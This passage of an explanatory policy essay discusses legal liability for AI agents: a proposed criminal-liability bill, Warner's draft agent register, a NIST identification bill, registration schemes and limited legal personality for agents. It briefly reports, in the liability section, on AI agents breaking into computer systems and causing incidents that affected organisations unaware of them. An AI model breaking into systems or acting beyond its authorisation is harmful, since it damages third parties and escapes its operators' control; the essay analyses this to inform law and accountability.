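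Criminal liability could also make companies look less carefully for incidents involving their agents and tell fewer people about them. According to Mondaq, Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing its own test records, and two of the three organisations affected hadn't noticed anything. Legislators could encourage companies to report incidents by treating prompt disclosure as a partial defence.

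Hawley argues for the bill on the grounds that companies would train agents more carefully if they had to answer for the damage. That's plausible, but civil liability provides much of the same incentive, and a court can order compensation without proof of a guilty mind. Prison is easier to justify for someone who knew that an agent was breaking into systems and kept it running. The bill's test for companies that run agents is fairly close to that standard. Its test for developers is harder to defend as a criminal rule, though it would be a reasonable basis for compensation.

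The bill hasn't become law. MeriTalk reported in its headline that the senators had introduced it, but Hawley's own release, carried by Targeted News Service, says "announced". If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for AI safety laws but calls the laws' scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted new rules for the industry. In June 2026 he did order the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for hacking, but an executive order can't remove the requirement of intent.

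### Registering agents

Liability rules are of little use to a victim who can't find out whose agent caused the harm. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner circulated a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would create a register of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, providers would have to act prudently in the user's interest, keep records that the user can review, and get specific consent before handing authority to another agent. A contract couldn't waive the duties of loyalty and care, so the bill would limit how far a vendor could shift responsibility to its customers.

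Warner's draft concerns agents that act for individuals on large online platforms, so it probably wouldn't cover the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent. The draft had not been formally introduced by 1 July, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026). A more modest House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have NIST write standards within a year for identifying agents and whoever is behind them. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

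Blycha and colleagues propose going much further, by registering every agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company, with rules that software checks each time the agent acts. They argue that technical identity systems can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Registration would help the seal maker, whose sales agent could look up who is responsible for an order for 10,000 seals before accepting it. But the design is their own, and they list testing it in practice as an open question.

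A register of agents shows which company to sue, but not whether that company did anything wrong. Anyone who wants to use an agent for fraud will avoid registering it or use a false name. Software is also easy to copy, and some agents create sub-agents that last only a few minutes, so registering every copy and sub-agent could produce millions of useless entries.

It would be more practical to register the companies that run agents, and require each agent to give its company's number when it places an order or makes a payment. Car number plates similarly identify a car's keeper without describing how the car drives. Sellers could then refuse orders from agents without a number, which would give honest companies a reason to register and hinder dishonest ones.

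### Limited legal personality

Some proposals would let the agent itself hold duties. Leibo and colleagues treat legal personality as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can grant separately. An agent might be able to make contracts and face penalties without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. The law already gives legal personality to some things that aren't human. Companies can own property and be sued, and in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person to recognise its relationship with the local Māori people.

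Seizing an agent's funds, as a court can seize a ship, makes most sense if the agent has no owner to sue. The seal maker can already sue the agent's owner, the pump manufacturer.

Giving an owned agent legal personality could even leave victims worse off. Suppose the purchasing agent were a legal person with €5,000 of its own, and the seal maker had already made all 10,000 seals to a size that nobody else uses. The agent would owe €20,000 but could pay only €5,000, so the seal maker would lose €15,000 while the manufacturer kept its money. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability in this way. That year, the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a special legal status for the most advanced robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and by 2020 the Parliament had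 turned against legal personality for AI.

Supporters could answer that the law should require each agent to have enough money or insurance to pay for its mistakes. That would protect the seal maker, but an insurer can cover the manufacturer for its agent's actions without the agent being made a legal person. For agents without owners, legislators could instead require hosting companies to know who is responsible for each agent they run, and to shut it down if that person dies or disappears and nobody takes over.
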